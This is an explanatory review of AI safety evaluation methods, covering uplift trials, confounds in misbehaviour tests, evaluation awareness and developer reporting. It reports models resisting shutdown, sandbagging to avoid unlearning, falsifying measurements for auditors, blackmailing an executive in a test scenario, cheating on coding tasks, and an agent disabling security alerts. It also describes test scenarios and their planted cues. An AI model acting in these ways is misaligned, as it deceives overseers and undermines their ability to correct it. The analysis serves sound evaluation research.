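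They also divided four of the tasks into steps and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps, more of the AI group than the control group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, and an early lead can reappear at every later step. Under the researchers' model of progress through the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

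*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording many such intermediate measurements instead of one yes-or-no test. That makes sense when few people finish, but researchers then need to specify beforehand which measurements will count.

Participants who used AI more didn't do better on the task that most people completed. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI use and success. But participants chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked for help more often. Randomisation protects only the comparison between the two assigned groups from this kind of bias.

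### Written tasks and physical tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do at a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The difference could mean that AI helps with knowledge but not with manual work, though it does not establish this. Epoch AI argues that existing tests miss physical obstacles to making a weapon and that answering sceptics will probably require physical uplift studies.

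The two trials differ in more than the kind of task, however. Some of Zhang's participants had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts. The ten without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, so they could carry what they learned into later tasks. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each in a single condition. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a person can be more accurate on many separate questions without being able to complete a sequence of tasks.

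A trial's design can also hide some of the benefit of AI. For one long task, Zhang's team gave every participant the published paper that described the method. The control group therefore didn't have to search for it, and finding relevant papers may be one of the things AI is most useful for.

### Trials in developers' system cards

Developers' own trials have generally been smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial of Claude 4, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trial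 showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The control group of six people had only the internet, ten people had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group, but the text of the card doesn't give the control group's average.

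Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, regardless of how the control group did. If both groups had averaged 1.5 failures, the result would have counted as notable even though AI had made no difference. If AI had cut the average from 12 failures to 4, the result would not have counted. The threshold is suited to testing whether people with this model can write a workable protocol, but not to measuring uplift.

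An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is more helpful, because each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 users had three. The Opus 4.5 group also had its own control group of eleven people. Comparing each AI group with a control group that worked under the same conditions would remove the effect of the extra day, but chance could still affect the results.

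In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold was a single plan that graders judged to be both credible and substantially uplifted by the model, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met it. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the graders had to judge uplift by estimating what the participants could have done alone. The sample was also small. If one in ten such users could produce a plan that met the threshold, a trial of ten would still find none 35% of the time.

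### Comparing models with experts

A human baseline is the score people get on a test, which researchers compare with the score of a model or of people using one. On three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. The novices had generous time limits, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Extra time could explain part of the novices' lead unless both groups had the same limit on the questions they both answered.

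Scoring rules can also make experts look weak. On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of Zhang's benchmarks, Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, while the expert baseline that Anthropic uses is an average of 22.1%. In the format that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question contains four to ten statements, and a respondent has to identify all the true ones. An expert who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get a five-statement question right only 24% of the time. The model's lead is still real if it answered under the same rule, but a score of 22% doesn't mean that experts misjudge most of the statements.

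Models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices weren't getting the best out of the models. In one long task, participants received the key paper while models working alone had to find suitable sources themselves, so the conditions favoured the participants.

Anthropic matched the conditions more closely in a biological design task run with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. People had two to three hours, models had two hours of tool use, and the same rubric applied to both. Dyno had tested 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market in the field. But it had been collecting results since 2018, so some of these people probably used older software. Each model also had eight attempts, and comparing a model's best attempt with a person's only attempt would favour the model. The time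 limits are also not equivalent, because a model can write and run far more code than a person in two hours.

### People who won't work without AI

Random assignment can't correct for people who refuse to take part. METR (2026) encountered this problem in a study of how AI affects software developers' speed. The study does not measure any danger from AI.

In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own software projects, according to Fortune. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (interval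 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these later figures unreliable. More developers declined to participate because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who participated, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose half of a developer's tasks take ten hours each with or without AI, and the other half take ten hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI then saves 40% of the developer's time. If the developer submits all the tasks that AI doesn't speed up but only half of those it does, the experiment will show a saving of 27%. If the developer submits none of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show no saving. Randomly assigning the submitted tasks to be done with or without AI doesn't correct this error, because the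 missing tasks are never measured.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Because the two experiments differ in pay, developers and AI tools, the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up doesn't measure how much the tools improved. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates likely understate the benefit.

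It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would probably drive away more of the developers who rely on AI most.

The same problem could affect trials of dangerous capabilities. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so all their participants were willing to accept a chance of doing eight weeks of laboratory work without AI. As more people come to rely on AI, those willing to accept that chance may become less typical of the people who would misuse AI.

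### Slow trials and new models

A common objection to strict trials is that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues, who finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 practitioners who describe the same difficulty, saying that models and users' habits and skills all change quickly.

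Stricter methods would make trials even slower. The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, while Hong and colleagues used 0.05. The stricter threshold requires roughly 1.7 to 2 times as many participants for the same chance of detecting the same effect. The guidelines also recommend using the same model version for the whole trial, which makes the result easier to interpret but means participants keep using an old model after a new one comes out.

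An old trial can still help researchers interpret newer tests. They know how the models of mid-2025 scored on biology benchmarks and how little those models helped novices in Hong's laboratory. If a new model scores about the same, it would be surprising if it helped novices much more. If it scores much higher, the old trial is less reassuring, because nobody knows how higher scores on a written test translate into success in the laboratory.

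Developers need evidence before a release, and a three-day trial with a dozen people is easier to fit in than an eight-week one with 153. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's risk decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 and highlighted its dependence on human-intensive evaluations. Even a short trial may have to use an earlier version of the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its uplift trials on an earlier snapshot because they took longer than automated tests, then relied on automated tests to argue that the released model had comparable abilities.

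## Rival explanations in tests for misbehaviour

Other safety tests measure what a model itself does when it has a chance to deceive, sabotage or disobey. Testers write a scenario, typically a job with some files, emails and software tools, run the model through it many times, and record how often it misbehaves. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes sent falsified measurements to auditors and sometimes used a tool it had promised not to use. It also sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly on a test.

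Such a record shows what the model did but not why. A model that switches off a monitor may have misunderstood the task, followed one of two conflicting instructions, played the part the scenario seemed to call for, acted on a suggestion in one of the files, or had a motive of its own. Small changes in wording can matter, and Apollo found that the goals in GPT-5's standing instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was.

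### Shutdown tests and signing apes

In a test by Palisade Research, some leading models sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. Two other researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Gerson and Aditya report in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that the resistance vanished, even when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced. Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised Gerson and Aditya on that work, so the account is not independent.

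Some of Palisade's prompts had already told the model to allow the shutdown. But the model also had a task to complete, and telling it to allow the shutdown doesn't establish which instruction takes priority.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. Some of the ape researchers believed they had taught apes to use language, but later analysis of films of one chimpanzee, Nim, found that he was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI studies, which relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and clear hypotheses, and attributed human mental states to models without enough evidence.

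### Controls for a sandbagging scenario

Gerson and Aditya examined a scenario, based on earlier work by Apollo, in which a model seems to sandbag to save itself. The model learns that an arithmetic test will determine whether it can be deployed. According to a documentation file, any model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will undergo unlearning, a procedure that removes abilities. DeepSeek R1, an open model that can answer nearly all the questions, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%.

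R1's written reasoning suggested that the model was confused. It often quoted the sentence about determining whether it could be deployed, combined this with the 50% rule, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

To test this, Gerson and Aditya rewrote the scenario in two ways. Both versions left out the sentence about deployment and made the file longer. One labelled the rule as a note for developers that models should ignore. The other moved the rule to a log of changes at the end of the file, which listed the policy as still in effect. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in the other, close to its rate of scoring that low by mistake. With the combined changes, o3's rate fell to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explains the sandbagging.

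The rewrites don't quite establish that, because they made the request clearer but also made the threat easier to overlook, and one version included an instruction to ignore it. A model that wanted to stay deployed might also have scored higher under those conditions. Separating the explanations requires a version that clarifies the request and leaves the threat as prominent as before. The table shows the results expected under three explanations for the original scenario and three possible controls.

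| Version of the scenario | Model misread the request | Model treats any 50% limit as a target | Model wants to stay deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Low scores | Low scores | Low scores |
| Same threat, with a clear request for the model's best score | High scores | Low scores | Low scores |
| Same clear request, but results above 50% merely go into a different folder | High scores | Low scores | High scores |
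| Clear request, no 50% rule | High scores | High scores | High scores |

The last version also measures ordinary mistakes. Role play is harder to isolate, because a model playing a self-interested AI would produce the same scores as one that wanted to stay deployed. Testers could keep the threat the same and vary how much the scenario reads like a story. If the low scores appeared only in the story-like versions, role play would be the more likely explanation.

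### Building a less suggestive scenario

Gerson and Aditya derived five design principles from more than 20 test environments they had built. Two help researchers choose cases worth investigating. The behaviour should have several plausible causes or no obvious one, and it shouldn't be something anyone would expect from the model's training. The other three are more directly about confounds. Instructions should have one clear meaning, nothing in the environment should nudge the model towards the behaviour, and the situation should be one that could occur in real life.

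One of their own environments fails because it nudges the model. The model has to report on every file in a directory, and one file contains a message that appears to come from an earlier copy of the model. The message warns that reporting certain files will lead to "corrective training" and tells the model to leave this one out. If the model omits the file, it may be protecting itself or following a suggestion that came with a reason.

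Another environment is unrealistic. The model plays a number-guessing game whose code reveals where the answer is stored, and some models read the answer instead of guessing. Since no competent tester would leave the answer there by accident, a model could reasonably treat the leak as part of the puzzle.

An environment can satisfy one principle and fail another. Gerson and Aditya's example of clear instructions is a maths evaluation in which the model is told to solve the problems and report anything suspicious. The model then finds a note in which an earlier copy of itself admits to making the questions too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment. If the model conceals the note, it can hardly have misunderstood the instructions, but the note may have influenced it by setting an example.

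Gerson and Aditya also advise researchers to keep revising an environment until models show the behaviour of interest. This suits their purpose, which is to practise working out why models misbehave. But the misbehaviour rate in the finished environment is very weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers would have changed an environment with a low rate. Gerson and Aditya say that current models generally aren't misaligned enough to show these behaviours consistently unless the environment is somewhat contrived. They consider cheating and deception in realistic coding tasks more promising subjects.

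### Three kinds of claim

*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the ICML conference, addresses studies that describe AI failures in human terms such as deception or self-preservation. It distinguishes three kinds of claim by the evidence each one needs.

A behavioural claim states how often a model does something in a specified setting, according to a specified judge, such as "R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs". Such a claim needs a definition of the behaviour that others can apply, enough runs, and a reliable judge, but it doesn't need a theory of what caused the behaviour.

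A functional-impact claim is a claim that the behaviour has a harmful effect in plausible use. Researchers have to show that the effect persists when prompts, users and settings vary. If the claim is that a model misleads people, they normally have to test the model on people, because it isn't enough for another model to rate an answer as misleading.

A causal-mechanistic claim explains why the behaviour occurs, whether the cause lies in the model's training, the prompt, the harness or the model's internal workings. Researchers need to change the suspected cause, see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and rule out other explanations. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study of refusals in open models, in which researchers removed a pattern of internal activity that appeared to produce refusals. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general ability tests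 barely changed, so the researchers hadn't simply damaged the models.

A study can establish a narrow cause without first showing any practical harm, so these are not three stages that every project must go through. Researchers make a mistake when they describe evidence of behaviour in words that imply a cause. Saying that R1 "tried to avoid unlearning" is a claim about motive, which the 60% figure alone doesn't support.

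The team ran their own experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, seems to make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They gave the same responses to different judges and varied the cut-off for counting a response as misaligned. Across these variations, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on odd but harmless material. The model gave misaligned answers in 5.88% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52% after training on scatological material. Researchers who compare a model trained on harmful material with only the untrained original could therefore blame the harmful content for an effect that unusual training can produce by itself. A better control would be a model given equally unusual but harmless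 training. The two percentages depend on the model and the judge, so they can't simply be subtracted from another study's result.

Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily avoid confounds. Some researchers use probes, small classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes on honest material that resembled deception, such as sarcasm or a deceptive sentence the model had only been asked to translate. The probes often classified this material as deceptive, possibly because they were responding to falsehoods or to the subject of deception rather than to an intention to deceive.

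### Blackmail through a third party

Even a purely behavioural claim can be wrong if the scoring misses some forms of the behaviour. The Prism project, which uses AI agents to run controlled experiments on evaluations, found such a flaw in Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test. In the test's best-known scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails him.

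Prism's agents ran the scenario on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used separate judges to look for any use of the affair as leverage. In one set of 120 runs, the test's own scorer flagged all 72 in which the model pressured the executive directly, but none of the 39 in which it worked only through someone else, for example by urging a colleague to confront him.

This flaw can make an ineffective change look like a safety improvement. The agents removed lines from the prompt that encouraged the model to work independently and to consider whether it could keep pursuing its goals. The share of runs in which the model used the affair fell only from 96% to 90%, but the share in which it used the affair directly against the executive fell from 74% to 26%. In another experiment, they told the model that someone was monitoring its private notes, and direct use fell from 81% to 55%. Across these two changes,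 the original scorer reported 25 to 52 points less blackmail, while the broader measure fell by only 6 to 7.5 points, which chance could explain.

The agents also tested whether the prompt's encouragement to act independently caused the blackmail. They removed it in one set of runs and replaced it with a neutral sentence of about the same length in another, because shortening a prompt might itself affect the model. The model used the affair in 85% of runs with the original prompt, 88% without the encouragement and 90% with the neutral sentence. The encouragement is therefore unlikely to be the cause in GPT-4.1, but the scenario still puts a threat and a means of blackmail in the same inbox.

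Prism also produced a false alarm. An early experiment suggested that removing the line about goals reduced Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%, but the judge had agreed only moderately with a second judge. When the agents repeated the experiment with a more reliable judge and 60 runs per condition, the rates were 78% with the line and 75% without it.

### Models that recognise a test

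A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. This evaluation awareness mainly distorts a comparison when it is more common in one condition than the other, or has a different effect in each. It is often more common in one condition because the feature the researchers want to study also makes the scenario look artificial.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by leading it to understand that high scores might block its deployment or trigger unlearning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and scored 99.6% on a third task, so there was no sign of sandbagging in the scores. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the samples without the incentive. The two conditions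 therefore differed in test awareness as well as in incentive, and GPT-5.5 might have answered honestly because it suspected it was being tested.

The scores limit how much that explanation can account for. Only 0.4% of the results on the third task were wrong. Even if every error came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would still have been right in more than 99% of those. GPT-5.5 therefore did well whether or not it showed awareness. It may still have recognised the test in the samples without clear signs, but not written that it had.

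A model's written reasoning is the main evidence that it is aware of being tested, and that reasoning can be incomplete. Apollo tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautioned that fewer written signs of awareness could mean either less awareness or awareness that is harder to see, as quoted in Forkast. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

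### Awareness across generations of models

Each generation of models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026. More capable models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A scenario that seems realistic to one generation may therefore look artificial to the next. OpenAI warns that this can make misbehaviour seem rarer or more common in tests than it is in real use.

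Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave in 10% of runs when they don't recognise a test and in 2% when they do. The old model recognises 20% of tests and the new one 80%. The old model's measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%, and the new one's is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The new model appears to misbehave less than half as often, although both would misbehave equally often in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

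OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness (quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence that the two models behave similarly outside tests. Comparisons between companies can also go out of date. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that seeing much less bad behaviour in future models could make it more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

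Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real use of the coding tool Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's report of the study. The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

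The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. When they correctly guessed that it tested whether they respected warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it tested whether they resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attack has a reason to ignore it. These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because some scenarios may have been both harder to pass and easier to misread. But Hsu and Arnesen also experimented with what they told the models. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the correct objective raised the success rate and naming a wrong one lowered it.

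The tests and real cases were only approximately matched, and other models may respond differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong author writing as peralice took a coding task that offered an opportunity to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Anthropic model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
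|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The gap between the models is 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so giving both models the same prompt doesn't remove the confound. The line also contained a hint about what the test measured, which may be why it had an effect and Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not. The results come from a single environment, and the author calls them very tentative.

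Testers can record signs of test awareness in every condition and compare test results with behaviour in real use. Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test is riskier. If the incentive to sandbag prompts these mentions, this removes runs only from the condition with that incentive, and the remaining runs may no longer be comparable across conditions.

### Acting on an unexplained failure

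Critics of stricter standards reply that waiting for an explanation could be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent, and that the risks of AI may be especially hard to measure. They think evidence of behaviour alone can justify closer monitoring, further investigation, and disclosure in a system card. But they object to presenting uncertain evidence as settled, because this can divert attention from real vulnerabilities and damage the field's credibility.

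Misbehaviour matters to users even when it results from confusion. Infobae recounts a case at OpenAI in which an agent switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered them. This misunderstanding can explain the agent's action without a hostile motive, but the alerts were still off. Real users often give ambiguous instructions, so a model that resists shutdown only when its instructions conflict could still cause trouble outside the laboratory.

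If other testers can reproduce such a failure, the developer can restrict the model's permissions before anyone knows the cause. Reproducing a rare failure may take many runs. If it occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 more for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

Reproducing a test result doesn't establish how often a model misbehaves in general. R1's apparent sandbagging rate fell from about 60% to 4.2% after changes to a few lines of text, so neither figure describes the model in general. To estimate how often a model misbehaves in practice, testers need a representative sample of the situations in which it will be used, and evidence that it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

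The cause of misbehaviour matters most when a developer is choosing a lasting fix. Clearer instructions may solve the problem if an agent disables its monitor because two instructions conflict, but they may only teach the agent which actions testers are watching for if it is trying to escape oversight.

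## What developers' evaluation reports state and omit

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor," it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. People outside the company can assess such a claim only if they know how it ran the tests on both models. For most of them, the main source of that information is the new model's system card.

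In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading these reports as biologists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. Researchers might find that treated cells contain less of a protein and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells would also contain less if they broke the protein down faster. A fall in a model's rate of harmful answers can also have other explanations, and readers need details of the test to rule them out.

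### The details a reader needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a checklist of such details. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The checklist is for benchmarks, not uplift trials or red teaming, but most of it also applies to other safety tests.

| Detail in the STREAM checklist | Why it matters when comparing two models |
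|---|---|
| Number and type of questions, and the scoring method | Multiple-choice and open-ended scores aren't interchangeable |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | A judge may be more lenient towards one model |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | The tested version may differ from the released one |
| Elicitation techniques | Testers may have tried harder with one model |
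| Average or maximum score, uncertainty and number of runs | One model's best run isn't comparable with another's average |
| Results under alternative conditions | The ranking may depend on the setup |
| Human or other baseline, and how its conditions differed | People may have had a harder version of the test |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Without them, any score might seem to support the conclusion |

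The checklist covers a test of one model. A reader comparing two models needs the same details for both and, where those details differ, some reason to think the difference didn't affect the scores. If a developer fully describes the elicitation of its new model but says nothing about the old one, the reader can't tell whether it put equal effort into both.

STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could receive full marks for completely describing a bad one. For example, the developer could state that the test's judge agrees with human experts only half the time. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, would add the circumstances of an evaluation, including the computing resources and data available to the testers and any independent review. An Audit Card could show that the testers had much less computing power for one model than for another.

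### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM checklist to grade OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and the other seven by none. The developers had written the reports before STREAM existed.

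The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria than this combined score suggests. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory benchmark, but 8 of 22 for a set of long biological questions. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19. The reports also differed in what they omitted. All three reports included versions of the same virology test, but only Google's gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI's and Anthropic's gave human scores.

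None of the three reports included an example question from a benchmark, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. One evaluation in Anthropic's report used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether these questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. With only 33 questions, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so only a large difference between two models would be distinguishable from chance.

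The o3 report shows how a missing detail can make two models look equally capable. On the virology test, OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later tested both models in a harder format that requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI's comparison treated both models alike, so the format didn't confound it. The easier format may have been unable to distinguish them because both had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change. OpenAI stated which format it used, but readers had no explanation of what the easier format might hide. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation of the harder format.

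Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They acknowledge that this comparison is also confounded, because on the virology test the experts answered in the harder format and Gemini in the easier one.

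Grading reports requires judgement, and all three researchers had helped write the standard they applied. To limit the effect of individual opinion, two of them graded most tests independently, all three discussed disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Reed and colleagues don't claim that the results describe later reports, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

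### Developers' reports and outside studies

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined many more reports but on different subjects. They reviewed 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 183 later sources, 152 of which came entirely from outsiders. They looked for evaluations of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators.

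The scale for detail on each subject ran from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). Developers' own reporting averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

The gap results partly from the method. A developer's report received a zero for every subject it left out. The researchers found outside studies by searching for the subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed papers from their search of the academic literature. If a developer and a university team each published an equally thorough evaluation of bias and nothing else, the university's study might score 3 for bias, while the developer's report would then average 3/7, or 0.43, across the seven subjects. The figures are good evidence that developers leave out many subjects, but weaker evidence that they describe their published tests less thoroughly than outside researchers do.

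Developers' reporting has also declined in some areas, particularly on bias and environmental costs. For instance, Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for Llama 2 in 2023 but 1 for Llama 4 in 2025. Both scores are for the same company, so the arrival of less open companies can't explain the fall. Meta still scored 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4, so the decline isn't uniform. When a developer stops publishing a test's results, readers can no longer use its reports to compare the new model with the old one on that subject, and outsiders can't always get the missing information themselves. They can test a public model for bias, but they need the developer's data to work out how much energy its training used.

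The researchers also interviewed anonymous model developers. One said that environmental impact had become a touchy subject, and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Another said that developers often run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. The researchers don't present the interviews as representative. They attribute much of the gap in coverage of privacy and moderators' labour to a lack of reliable methods.

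### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards such as filters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* criticises reporting only the results with safeguards in place, citing a 2025 review by Bowen and colleagues. These results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. The review predates 2026, when Anthropic published some results from tests run without the usual safeguards, including those from the agent tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and the biological trials of Claude Mythos Preview.

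Readers need results from tests with and without safeguards because a new model can be more dangerous than the old one without safeguards but less dangerous with them. In a hypothetical example, testers measure the share of harmful tasks each model completes.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 6% |
| New model | 60% | 3% |

With safeguards, the new model completes 3% of harmful tasks and the old one completes 6%. Without them, the new model completes 60% and the old one 40%. If a share *q* of attackers can get past the safeguards completely, the new model completes 60*q* + 3(1 − *q*) per cent of all attempted tasks, and the old one completes 40*q* + 6(1 − *q*) per cent. The new model is therefore safer if *q* is below 3/23, or about 13%, and more dangerous if *q* is above that. A reader who sees only one column of the table can't calculate this threshold.

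Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question scores low whether or not it could have answered correctly. The STREAM checklist therefore covers which safeguards were active and how testers adapted their elicitation to them.

Anthropic could separate some of these effects by running the same tests on its two newest products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The comparison would show the effect of Fable's stricter safeguards without any change of model. It wouldn't show how the model behaves with no safeguards, because Mythos still has some.

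Testing without safeguards is risky. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026) that some models have reached beyond their test environments and that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. Anthropic introduced real-time monitoring for web-search tests that still need a connection. A developer may therefore have a good reason not to run a test without safeguards, but readers need to know that it didn't run one.

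### Results that would change the conclusion

A report can describe its tests well without supporting its conclusion. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported high scores on dangerous capabilities and then concluded that their models weren't too dangerous, usually without explaining why. He also thought the companies weren't drawing out their models' full abilities, and that outsiders had too little information to tell how much the scores understated those abilities.

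*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded that its models didn't meaningfully help novices create biological threats, although its tests suggested that they outperformed human experts. OpenAI described the models as close to being able to give such help, but didn't say how it had reached its conclusion or what results would have changed its mind.

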